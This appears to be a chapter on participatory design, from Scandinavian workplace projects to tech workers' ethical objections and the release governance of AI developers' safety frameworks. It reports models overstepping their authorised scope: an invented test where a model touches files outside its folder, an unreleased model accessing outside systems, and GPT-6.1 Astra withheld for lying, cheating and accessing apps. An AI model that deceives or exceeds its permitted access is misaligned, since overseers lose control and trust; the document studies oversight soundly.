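In 1990 researchers from Aarhus University began the AT project with the local branch of the Danish National Labour Inspection Service, which checks companies' health and safety. Between 40 and 50 people at the branch took part, including inspectors, secretaries, engineers and lawyers. Unlike the earlier projects, it included managers from the start, and the researchers offered their help to the whole organisation.

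Bødker, who worked on it, describes how the team decided when managers should take part. The managers agreed to stay away from a half-day future workshop held during a monthly staff meeting, because the researchers had found that people criticise less freely in front of their bosses, so ideas get lost. A three-day seminar followed, with ten people from the office and six researchers. Managers took part in the seminar, but they got no special speaking time and played the organisational game on the same terms as everyone else. Afterwards the researchers left a prototype in the office for two days so that other staff could try it.

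The branch could not decide everything itself. With the researchers' help, it proposed replacing the terminals that connected it to a central mainframe with networked personal workstations. Headquarters in Copenhagen then decided to buy PCs for the branch, though the researchers had wanted a different platform for their prototypes. The researchers considered leaving but stayed on, more as consultants, to advise on purchases, train staff and help them adapt standard software. Two inspectors later officially took on the job of tailoring programs for their colleagues. Bødker reports that the staff were proud of how they used the word processor and had long forgotten that this way of using it came from the project.

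The secretaries did less well. Once inspectors had PCs, they could write their own letters, and most of the secretaries feared losing their jobs. Bødker says this fear surfaced mainly as individual frustration rather than collective action. The researchers had worked mostly with volunteers, who got the new computers, the trips to seminars and management's attention. An office committee of managers and employee representatives was supposed to agree on technology policy, but it stayed rather passive.

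Inspectors and managers also disagreed about the work itself. Management was very concerned with efficiency, while most inspectors cared more about the quality of an inspection. One question was whether the service should make as many demands on companies as possible or work with them over a longer period to improve working conditions. Safety testers at an AI lab could similarly disagree with their managers about whether to run more tests or investigate fewer results more thoroughly, and better software would not resolve the disagreement.

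At the end of 1991 a new top manager arrived who had not shared the earlier experiences and had less trust in an outside project. The researchers met a backlash, and Bødker wrote that it was easy to be "seduced by a friendly atmosphere until the real power issues show up". In hindsight, she thought it would have been better to define everyone's roles and interests more clearly. She also admitted that the team had sometimes worked with a group without paying much attention to its members' relative positions in the organisation, and that this might have been a bigger problem than they realised. Even getting people relief from their normal workload had been difficult at times.

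This is a strong admission because it comes from someone who had worked on UTOPIA and was familiar with the argument about conflict between workers and employers. The researchers had analysed possible conflicts, kept managers out of one meeting and insisted on equal terms in another. Even so, they could easily overlook people who had not volunteered, and the arrangement depended on managers who could leave.

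### From union politics to design technique

By 2000 several of the UTOPIA researchers thought they had become "more of designers than of politicians". Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall that in the early 1980s they concentrated on struggle, negotiations, vetoes, laws and agreements, and were weak on design methods. Twenty years later they had many methods and the more pragmatic aim of helping workers and managers get on well and making work more rewarding.

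The researchers give a serious argument for the change. In the early 1980s the unions were strong and had new laws on their side, but management opposed their ideas for changing work, and they opposed management's technology. Work did not become much more rewarding. By the 1990s the unions were weaker, but companies were reorganising work in the direction the unions had once proposed, with support from top managers. The researchers also argue that participation is a way of learning as well as a form of democracy, so a designer who has watched a typographer use a mock-up will build a better tool whether or not the typographer belongs to a union.

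But the companies reorganised when their managers came to see employees' skills as a resource, so staff had to wait for management to change its mind. The same researchers observed that, where participation did change a workplace, a local union was often one of the main players. They warned against confusing the popularity of their methods with political influence.

Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, report that major American software companies were coming to accept that they should design with users, and that techniques based on participatory design were widely used. Some of this practice had no union history. Asaro (2000), in *Transforming Society by Transforming Technology*, traces participatory design partly to the Scandinavian projects and partly to Joint Application Design, a trademarked method for planning software in meetings between developers and users.

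Kuhn and Winograd cite Tom Erickson of Apple, who proposed judging participation by how directly users deal with designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they help to shape, and how much control they have over decisions. The early Scandinavian projects scored high on all four measures, partly because labour agreements gave workers' representatives significant control. A company can do well on the first three by running long, thorough workshops and still keep every decision for itself.

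Participants can then become like the "hostages" that Kraft and Bansler saw in management's project groups. Bødker noted in 1996 that participants often cannot even call a meeting of colleagues during working hours, although everyone treats what they say as the view of "the users".

Bødker and Kyng went further in 2018, arguing that most projects had come to focus on short-term collaboration, had low technical ambitions, and avoided conflict because the researchers wanted to do good. They said politics had been reduced to how researchers should behave towards users. Stewart-Halevy makes a more pointed complaint in *News from Nowhere*, counting mock-ups, games and similar props among the "extractive objects and devices" of participatory design. On this view, a mock-up is a tool for getting knowledge out of people, and what they receive in return depends on who owns the result.

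The evidence supports using design workshop methods, but with lower expectations. They brought out knowledge that interviews had missed and helped a union write better demands. None of these cases shows a workshop alone making an unwilling employer change how it organised work.

TCO, a Swedish union confederation for professional employees with 1.3 million members, found a way to influence technology without persuading each employer. It began certifying computer equipment, especially screens, against its own standards. By 2000 more than 100 million people worldwide were using equipment with its label, mostly without knowing that a union had issued it. Manufacturers wanted the label because it helped them sell. TCO needed both the technical knowledge to write the standards and customers who cared about the result.

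### An invented workshop on a failed safety test

In this invented example, ten engineers and two managers at an AI developer spend a day redesigning how the company reports and acts on a failed pre-release test. They use the folder test described earlier, which a new model fails if it oversteps more often than the model it replaces.

The engineers meet in the morning without the managers, as the staff in Aarhus did. They complain that a failure usually appears at the release meeting as one red square on a crowded slide, and that the person who ran the test is rarely there to explain it. Nobody can remember who decided to go ahead the last time a model failed. They make a paper mock-up of a new report, with room for the result, three examples of what the model did, the tester's judgement, and the name of the person who makes the decision.

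After lunch the managers join them and the group acts out a failure. An engineer plays the release manager, and a manager plays the engineer who ran the test. The new model touched files outside the folder in 9 of 200 runs, compared with 4 of 200 for the old one. The launch is in three days.

The "release manager" asks whether the difference is real. With so few failures, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Running the test 2,000 times on each model would give a much clearer answer, but it would take two days and computers that another team has booked. The paper report has no space for a repeat test, so someone tapes one on. Then the manager who is playing the tester asks whether the launch will wait for the new result, and nobody knows.

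In an interview, the engineers would probably have said they would repeat the test. When they act out the situation with a launch date on the wall, they discover that repeating the test may achieve nothing if the company releases the model in the meantime. The manager also learns what it is like to report a failure without knowing whether anyone will act on it.

By the end of the day, the group has sorted its ideas by what it can settle on the spot:

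| Decision | What the workshop can settle | Where it needs management's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How staff carry out the check | What goes in the report, who writes it and how to choose the examples | Computing time for repeat tests, and a promise not to cancel them to save a launch date |
| What standard the model must meet | A proposal for how many runs a fair comparison needs and how large a gap should count | Adopting the proposal as the company's standard |
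| What follows if the model fails | A proposal that the launch should wait for the repeat test | Whether the launch waits, who may override the result, and whether that person must give written reasons |

The engineers can start using the new report the next morning if nobody above them objects. This is an improvement, because a clear account of a failure is harder to overlook than a red square. But the ten engineers cannot outvote the two managers on anything in the right-hand column, because the company has not given the workshop a vote.

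The two managers might not have the authority either. If executives decide on releases, the managers can only promise to pass the proposal on, much as the Aarhus office could only send its technology plan to Copenhagen. The engineers would then only have been consulted. Co-decision would require someone with authority over releases to commit the company in writing to withholding a failed model until staff or their representatives agree.

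The engineers may find it harder to ask for this after a pleasant afternoon of role play, when they may be tempted to leave overrides for another meeting. They may also depend on the same two managers for their next assignment. Management could later say that engineers had designed the reporting process, even though they never agreed to the part that lets an executive ignore the report. The engineers' colleagues might also object, since nobody elected the ten volunteers. If one of the managers leaves, the replacement may see no reason to keep an informal promise made at a workshop.

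## What happens when software and AI staff raise concerns

Researchers have studied real technology staff in much the same position as the ten invented engineers. Some had staff design a checklist or play a game about how products might cause harm. Others asked staff what had happened when they objected to something at work. Most of this research concerns ethical questions such as fairness and privacy, and little of it concerns catastrophic risks from AI. The situations are similar, though, because in both cases an employee is telling an employer something that could delay or stop a product.

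### A fairness checklist designed with practitioners

By 2020 many organisations had published principles for ethical AI, and some had turned them into checklists, usually without involving the people who would have to use them. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, thought this was a mistake, partly because of what happened in aviation. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the pre-flight checklists, airlines seldom adapted them, and pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks. After a series of crashes in the 1980s, researchers concluded that the lists were only part of the problem, because an airline's procedures and culture also affected whether crews used them properly.

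Madaio's team, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They were mainly product managers, data scientists, engineers and designers, who together worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. The researchers first interviewed 14 people about how they dealt with fairness problems. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some Microsoft colleagues drafted a checklist covering a product's life from the first idea to after launch.

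The team then held 27 workshops of 90 minutes each, with 38 participants in all. Participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, add or remove, and coloured dots beside items that would be especially easy or hard for their team. The researchers revised the draft after the first and second rounds of workshops.

The practitioners said that fairness work mostly depended on individuals who happened to care about it. One said there was no set point at which anyone was supposed to speak up, so the only way to do it was by "being this annoying squeaky wheel". Another had heard senior staff on a panel tell junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers. This participant wanted everybody to have a "big red button", a phrase from software security, and to be able to press it without becoming known as a troublemaker.

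A checklist could help by making it somebody's job to ask awkward questions. Suppose a tester suspects that a speech-recognition system works badly for people with certain accents. Without a checklist, the tester has to interrupt a launch meeting to say so, and colleagues may remember who caused the delay. If a checklist requires the team to compare error rates between groups and report the result before every launch, the tester is only doing assigned work.

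Some participants had seen this happen with accessibility, the effort to make software usable for disabled people. One said teams used to launch products despite accessibility problems, but that these problems "definitely block shipping" now that the company has formal checks. Madaio and colleagues also cite research on surgery, where checklists made nurses more willing to raise safety concerns and surgeons more likely to listen.

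Many participants thought a fairness checklist would work only if their leaders made fairness a priority. They also worried that teams would tick the boxes without thinking. One warned that any numerical target would be easy to game. The final checklist has no such targets, and each team defines its own fairness criteria.

The checklist is also weak on what should happen after a bad result. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one item, under which a team that finds a possible harm should revise the system or, if it can't, document why and "consider aborting". Management can consider this and launch anyway. The checklist therefore makes it more likely that a check takes place and that someone reports the result, but it doesn't give staff the power to stop a launch.

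When the 2020 paper appeared, the researchers had not tried the checklist on a real project. They based their case that it would protect people on what practitioners expected and on experience with other checklists. In the 2024 study, 13 practitioners from seven organisations, three of whom had already used the checklist, worked through how they would adapt it to their own products. This took a lot of planning, negotiation and persuasion, which colleagues and employers tended not to value as real work. Participants also disagreed about who should lead it. An engineer who volunteers to adapt a safety checklist could do a lot of work for little credit.

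### A card game about what could go wrong

A checklist may also discourage people from raising concerns that aren't on it. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, call this "discursive closure", a term from research on organisations. The standard makes a narrow set of complaints legitimate and implicitly rules out the rest. With a fairness checklist for face recognition, for example, a team might discuss whether the system works equally well on every skin colour but never ask whether the company should sell it to the police. To prevent this, an organisation has to create a "license to critique", or permission to raise concerns that the standard does not list.

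Company discussions about ethics are usually confidential, so the researchers gave teams a game to play instead. They recruited four groups of people who already worked together, 16 people in total. Two groups came from an American technology multinational, one came from a European streaming company, and one was made up of activists concerned with policing and prison technology in their city.

In the game, What Could Go Wrong?, players draw a card naming a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. They combine it with cards naming a type of user or an event, such as a blind user, random crashes or locusts, and discuss possible harms. Each group played for 90 minutes, and 15 of the 16 people then gave individual interviews comparing the game with ethics discussions at work.

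The company staff said a great deal at work depended on what counted as in scope, meaning what a team thinks it can or will act on. Calling a concern out of scope dismisses it gently, because nobody has to argue that it is wrong. Staff narrowed the scope further when they were short of time, wanted a problem with a technical solution, or thought ethics was a specialist's job. One participant said that when someone brought up the effect of large language models on the climate, the discussion ended because the team had been told to use the models. A safety team at an AI lab could be in a similar position if its remit covers how to test a model but not whether to release it.

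Managers also affected what people were willing to say. One player felt freer because nothing said in the game would affect next month's pay. Another talked about surveillance software on staff laptops, but said she would not have done so with managers in the room. The researchers who ran the AT project in Aarhus kept managers out of their first workshop for the same reason. One of the American teams played with its manager, and its members said they had not held back. But this team's job was to assess the ethics of the company's products, so its members were used to criticising them. They may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher that their manager made them nervous.

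The game did get people to talk more widely. The card about random crashes led one man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it before, although they often discussed safety together. Another participant said the game had helped her see "who my allies are in this fight".

People spoke freely because what they said had no consequences. A participant who had been through similar training recalled that colleagues became defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that games were unlikely to change products directly, but might help people find allies for later collective action. One of the researchers, Nikolas Martelaro, had helped invent the game, so he had no obvious reason to play down its effects. But the team did not track the groups over the following months, so both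 conclusions are predictions.

The way people express a concern also affects how others receive it. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), by the same lead researcher, draws on 75 interviews with technologists. Many regarded ethics tasks as a chore, and on one team the only woman, a machine-learning engineer, kept getting the release paperwork because she had done it once. Concerns gained some legitimacy when people put them into numbers or automated tests, while those based on personal experience often did not. This helps safety testers at AI labs, because much of their work produces numbers. It helps less with concerns like those of OpenAI's expert testers, who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off even though its scores looked good.

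### Four scopes of concern

Employees who object to a real product can lose their jobs, and their employer can lose money. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they had done about them. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They sorted the concerns into four scopes, according to how far each one called the employer's goals into question.

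| Scope of the concern | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in simulations used for construction crane safety | The company investigated and found that someone had entered data wrongly |
| A feature | Rounding off map coordinates in a way that could deny people insurance | The client rejected a fix, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire him |
| A whole product | Telecoms equipment that an engineer suspected was used for government surveillance | He felt powerless because the product was already in use |
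| The organisation's purpose | A company whose business was payday lending | The engineer thought it was pointless to raise the matter |

The same interviewee reported both the crane bug and the insurance feature. After several widely reported crane accidents, everyone at the company was anxious to get the simulations right, so they took his warning seriously. In the insurance case, he suggested simply adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check them. He had lost belongings in a flood and knew why people needed the cover. The client told him she didn't care, and he eventually quit. Both problems were small and technical, and he was equally competent to spot them. The main difference was whether the people paying for the work wanted the problem solved.

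Wider concerns are harder to resolve, partly because engineers cannot fix them by changing the code, as they would a rounding error. No code change will satisfy someone who thinks the product should not exist. The company also has more to lose by agreeing. The engineer at the payday lender said, "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

Even a narrow concern can go unaddressed if the fix takes too much work. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track employees' locations, although most of them would install it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. His boss agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work.

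In an AI lab, a bug might be an error in a safety test that makes a model look safer than it is. A concern about a feature might be that an AI agent has access to a user's whole disk by default. A concern about a product might be that the company should not release a particular model. The broadest concern would be that the company should stop building more capable models altogether, as some of the employees Mills interviewed believed. Managers have good reasons to welcome bug reports. Engineers invited to co-design safety practices will probably make the most progress on bugs and features, where they can solve the problem without asking the company to give up a launch.

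Some AI developers say that safety is part of their purpose, so their engineers might hope to present even a broad concern as loyalty to the company's mission. One interviewee, who worked in the aid sector, made a similar appeal, quoting the organisation's code of ethics to argue that managers should either spend more on vetting the employers in a job-matching application or slow the project down. After the interviewee raised an ethical concern, a director told them that their career in the sector was more or less over.

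### Negotiating, refusing and leaving

Engineers often had more success when they framed an ethical concern as something their managers already cared about. One machine-learning researcher worried that others could use facial identification, in which a system works out who is in a picture, for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to switch to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team had too few people for the harder task. This did not commit the company to anything, and managers could have gone back to facial identification without contradicting themselves if the team had later grown.

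Others refused to do the work, openly or covertly. Some deliberately did it badly, including a programmer who wrote poor code for getting past spam filters. Some asked for another project, which was easier for senior people at companies with many projects. One company let any employee stay off military work. A rule like this protects people's consciences, but the company can give the same work to somebody else.

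The clearest successful refusal involved hospital software. An engineer who thought a rushed update would put patients at risk told his manager that he would not do it, and that the company would have to discipline or fire him. Management paused to reconsider whether the update was necessary. A safety tester would want the same kind of pause after a bad result, but the engineer had to risk his job to get it. Another interviewee thought ultimatums worked better when many people made them together, because a company can rarely do without a large part of its staff.

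When people left or turned work down, the effect depended on how easily the company could replace them. One person refused a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept the job and do it badly. Another contractor resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project.

Money affected who could take these risks. One interviewee had received life insurance money after his father's death and no longer needed the salary. Another knew that his parents would not let him become homeless. People with children, medical costs or no savings found it harder to object.

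Immigration status also mattered. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas who lose their jobs must find new ones very quickly or leave the country. An AI researcher on the same visa could earn a very high salary and still be unable to risk dismissal.

Many participants found it easier to speak up where they trusted their managers, but some said that a friendly boss made it harder. One remote worker felt more able to object because he had less of a relationship with his manager to protect. The engineer who reported the crane bug left several jobs over ethical concerns, and was once so upset about what he had been asked to do that he vomited in the car park before work. Hardly any participants mentioned unions, and one who had tried to organise colleagues had done so alone.

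Widder and colleagues looked for people with ethical concerns, and participants chose to respond, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are or how often objections succeed. They heard only engineers' recollections, and a manager might have described the insurance dispute differently. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. The study is most useful for understanding why only some objections get a hearing.

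### Larger surveys of software staff

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants did not need to have had an ethical concern, and 123 said their employer's software had ethical issues. Of these, 61 percent felt that the employer valued their opinions about such issues. About 25 percent said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem, and about 27 percent of those who answered a further question said that sharing their views with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the final product.

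These figures are more encouraging than the interviews, since most people who saw a problem reported having some influence. But Olson and colleagues did not separate answers by the scope of the concern. Someone who persuaded a team to reword a privacy notice could give the same answer as someone who stopped a product. The respondents also worked for more than 100 companies in many countries, and about a third lived in Africa, so their experience may be weak evidence about conditions at a large AI lab in San Francisco or London.

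For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2026) surveyed people closer to the AI industry, receiving complete responses in mid-2024 from 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area. Sixty percent worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 81 percent said the personal beliefs of the chief executive or founder influenced the design of the company's products "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

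The survey also asked developers what they would do if they felt pressure at work to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. About 74 percent said they would still build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

The example is vague, and many ordinary security features could help someone spy on people, so a developer might agree to build one without expecting any harm. But refusing is easier in a questionnaire than in a manager's office, so the 26 percent could be too high. That group also includes people who would only escalate the issue, and their managers might tell them to carry on. Miklian and Hoelscher did not have a random sample, and they describe their results as exploratory. Still, the answers fit the interviews, in which people with strong objections often felt they had little choice.

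None of these researchers set out to study staff at frontier AI developers. Mills's interviews with employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are much more relevant, but those employees mainly described what they feared their executives would do. To find out how much influence lab engineers have, a researcher would need to follow specific objections from the day someone raised them and record what the company did about each one. It would also help to record how large a change each engineer wanted, because a lab could act on nearly every report of a faulty test and still reject every request to delay a launch.

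### A proposal for participatory design with AI workers

In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (November 2025), Sydney Reis of the University of Oxford proposes using participatory design with the people who build AI. Reis argues that regulation alone will not make AI development responsible, because governments want powerful AI companies on their side and so have little incentive to restrain them. Reis therefore argues that some of the pressure should come from AI workers, meaning researchers and engineers in company and academic laboratories.

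Researchers usually use participatory design to help people with little influence over technology. Reis deliberately applies it instead to a relatively privileged group, AI workers. They would help develop tools or practices for thinking about how their work affects the wider world, including how their employer's position serves different governments and what kinds of resistance are possible from inside. Taking part would matter more than any resulting tool, because the discussions could prepare people to act together.

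In this position paper, Reis reports no participants, workshops or trial. The paper gives a reason to try participatory design with AI workers, but no evidence yet that it works.

The plan begins with workers examining their own situation, as the Norwegian metalworkers' study groups did, but the metalworkers had a local union behind them. Reis hopes that reflection will lead to collective action, but does not say who would negotiate for the participants or what they would do if the company refused. The card game suggests that one part of the idea is plausible, since people may well discover colleagues who share their concerns. A trial would also have to record whether those colleagues later made a demand together and how the company responded.

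### The charge of participation washing

Critics of participatory AI projects worry about "participation washing". They argue that participation can benefit the designers at the participants' expense, and can manufacture consent for decisions that were never democratic. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, trace this criticism to a 2022 paper by Sloane and colleagues. A lab might ask its researchers to comment on a draft safety framework, accept some wording changes, and reject every proposal that would have limited management's freedom to release a model. If it then announced that it had developed the framework with its own safety experts, outsiders might assume that those experts agreed with it.

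We can judge each project by how much power its participants had. Several researchers have developed ways to do this, and Kim and colleagues applied one to 37 AI projects. They found that the researchers or practitioners running a project usually decided whom to invite, and that many published accounts left out details of how they chose. After interviewing five researchers, they recommended better documentation and lasting relationships with participants.

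Lasting relationships are harder to recommend inside a company, because engineers already have a lasting relationship with the people who set their pay. Documentation looks more useful. A lab could publish how it chose the participants, what they proposed, which proposals management rejected and why, and whether the participants could refuse the result. Outsiders could then tell whether the lab had only consulted its engineers or had shared a decision with them.

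By this standard, the 2020 fairness checklist came from consultation. The researchers wrote the first draft, ran the workshops and decided what went into the final version. Consultation can be useful to the people consulted, and many of these practitioners wanted a formal process that would make it easier to raise concerns. It becomes participation washing when a company uses people's involvement to suggest that they agreed to something they had no power to refuse. The checklist was not participation washing, because Madaio and colleagues described their role openly and did not claim that the practitioners had approved the result.

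Engineers could ask for some protection against this before they take part. For example, they could join a workshop only if the company promises to publish the proposals it rejects alongside those it accepts. If management refused, the engineers would learn more about what it wanted from them before giving it any ideas.

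## Who decides under AI developers' safety frameworks

In the hypothetical workshop, nobody knew whether the launch would wait for a repeat test. Engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can find part of the answer in their company's published safety framework, which has rules on who reviews a model's risks and who approves its release. Under all three frameworks, people chosen by the company make the decision.

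### From a test result to a release

Suppose a new Anthropic model fails the folder test by changing files it had no permission to touch. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. They could use the failed test as evidence about whether the model might sabotage important work. Other staff then comment on the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence.

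The report and the staff comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with the model. They then send their decision, the report and the comments, including any criticism they ignored, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

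The board and the Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every release. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the procedure for staff comments applies to Risk Reports. An engineer may therefore get no formal chance to comment before a particular launch.

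The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to a staff veto, since the job includes approving decisions to develop or release models. But the company picks the officer, and the first two were co-founders. The policy also has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group sits between the testers and the chief executive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, staff run automated tests before a release and send the group a report on what the model can do. The group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If it has, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards and can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.

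At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse that decision. Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The Scandinavian unions had a similar problem with management's project groups, because management chose the employees who took part.

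The folder test doesn't fit this process very well. It measures whether a model stays within its instructions, while the framework's thresholds concern what a model could do in three dangerous fields, so a model could fail the test without crossing any of them. The result would matter mainly for a model that had already crossed a threshold, because one way to argue that such a model is safe is to show that it reliably follows instructions.

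Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. An internal governance body must approve a safety case before Google DeepMind releases a model widely, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases.

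It is harder to tell from outside who could overrule this forum. One critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed most of the April 2026 changes but called the new governance section "thin". It also objected that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
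| How staff carry out the check | Internal experts assess the risks; other staff comment | Staff run the tests; the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more | Staff test the model and prepare a safety case |
| What standard the model must meet | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy; the board approves them | The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes; leadership decides | The company sets and revises the capability levels |
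| What follows if the model fails | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and Trust must also approve in some cases | The chief executive or a delegate decides; the board can reverse it | The Launch Review forum decides on release |

### Who can rewrite the framework

A company can also change the standard instead of overriding a result. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive thought such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic still promises to delay sometimes, such as when it has a clear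 lead with a highly capable model.

The change affects staff as well as the public. Under the old policy, an engineer could point out that a model had reached a threshold and that the required protections were missing. Under the new one, they usually have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that their overall judgement is wrong. A flexible policy may lead to better decisions, but it gives employees fewer clear breaches to report.

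Only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can formally propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI wrote its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. The Safety Advisory Group, several named heads of department and executive leadership can propose updates to it, and the legal department oversees the process. At either company, an engineer can suggest a change to any of these people but has no formal right to propose one.

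OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, its highest capability level. By August 2026 it was still working on the update. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it improved its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the extra monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

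Management can also reorganise the people who do the testing. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the framework leaves decisions about resources to leadership.

### What the companies owe their staff

Anthropic promises to show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and a version with as little removed as possible to everyone with ordinary security clearance. Until July 2026, it promised the complete reports to everyone with that clearance. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That may be a good reason, but staff had no formal say in the change, and the board could narrow their access again.

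Anthropic also lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include at least one executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect whoever made the report from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It must notify the board promptly if it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk.

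OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although the company can withhold highly sensitive details. Employees can use the summary to learn whether leadership overrode the group's advice, for example by releasing a model without the stronger safeguards it recommended. They can also report possible breaches under the company's Raising Concerns Policy of October 2024, which prohibits retaliation. OpenAI's governance rules do not include a staff comment round like Anthropic's.

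Google's general code of conduct lets employees report suspected breaches and prohibits retaliation against them. It covers everything from harassment to bribery, so it isn't specifically a way to challenge the approval of a safety case.

The comments on Anthropic's Risk Reports are a form of consultation. The right to read a report or request a summary is weaker, because nobody has to ask staff for their views. A breach report can start an investigation, but executives or directors decide what to do about the findings. None of these arrangements amounts to co-decision, and unlike the Swedish act of 1977, none requires the company to negotiate with staff.

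### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had done poorly in two safety evaluations. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, it would probably have been much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help.

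In this case, management's decision was consistent with the safety test results. Engineers at OpenAI could reasonably take this as a sign that their findings now influence decisions more than they did with GPT-4o.

It is less clear who made the decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, explained it publicly but may not have made it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Ray and Moon, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI as a company. If OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated made the decision. But the failed tests concerned deception and authorised scope, which are not among the framework's three dangerous fields. OpenAI may have applied a separate standard for behaviour, since it had promised after the GPT-4o episode to let behaviour problems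 block a launch.

We also don't know whether anyone in management wanted to release the model. If the executives agreed with the testers from the start, we can learn little from the case about what happens when they disagree. The decision may also have been easier because OpenAI already had new products to sell. Gangwar notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. A failed test on a model that a company urgently needed would be a harder case.

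On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI proposed an earlier check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Engineers would presumably write much of this documentation, and they could raise a problem months before a launch date. But they would still need someone with authority to stop the training if the documentation was poor.

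### From exit agreements to whistleblower law

Before 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign its exit agreement. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that the agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

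After the report, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

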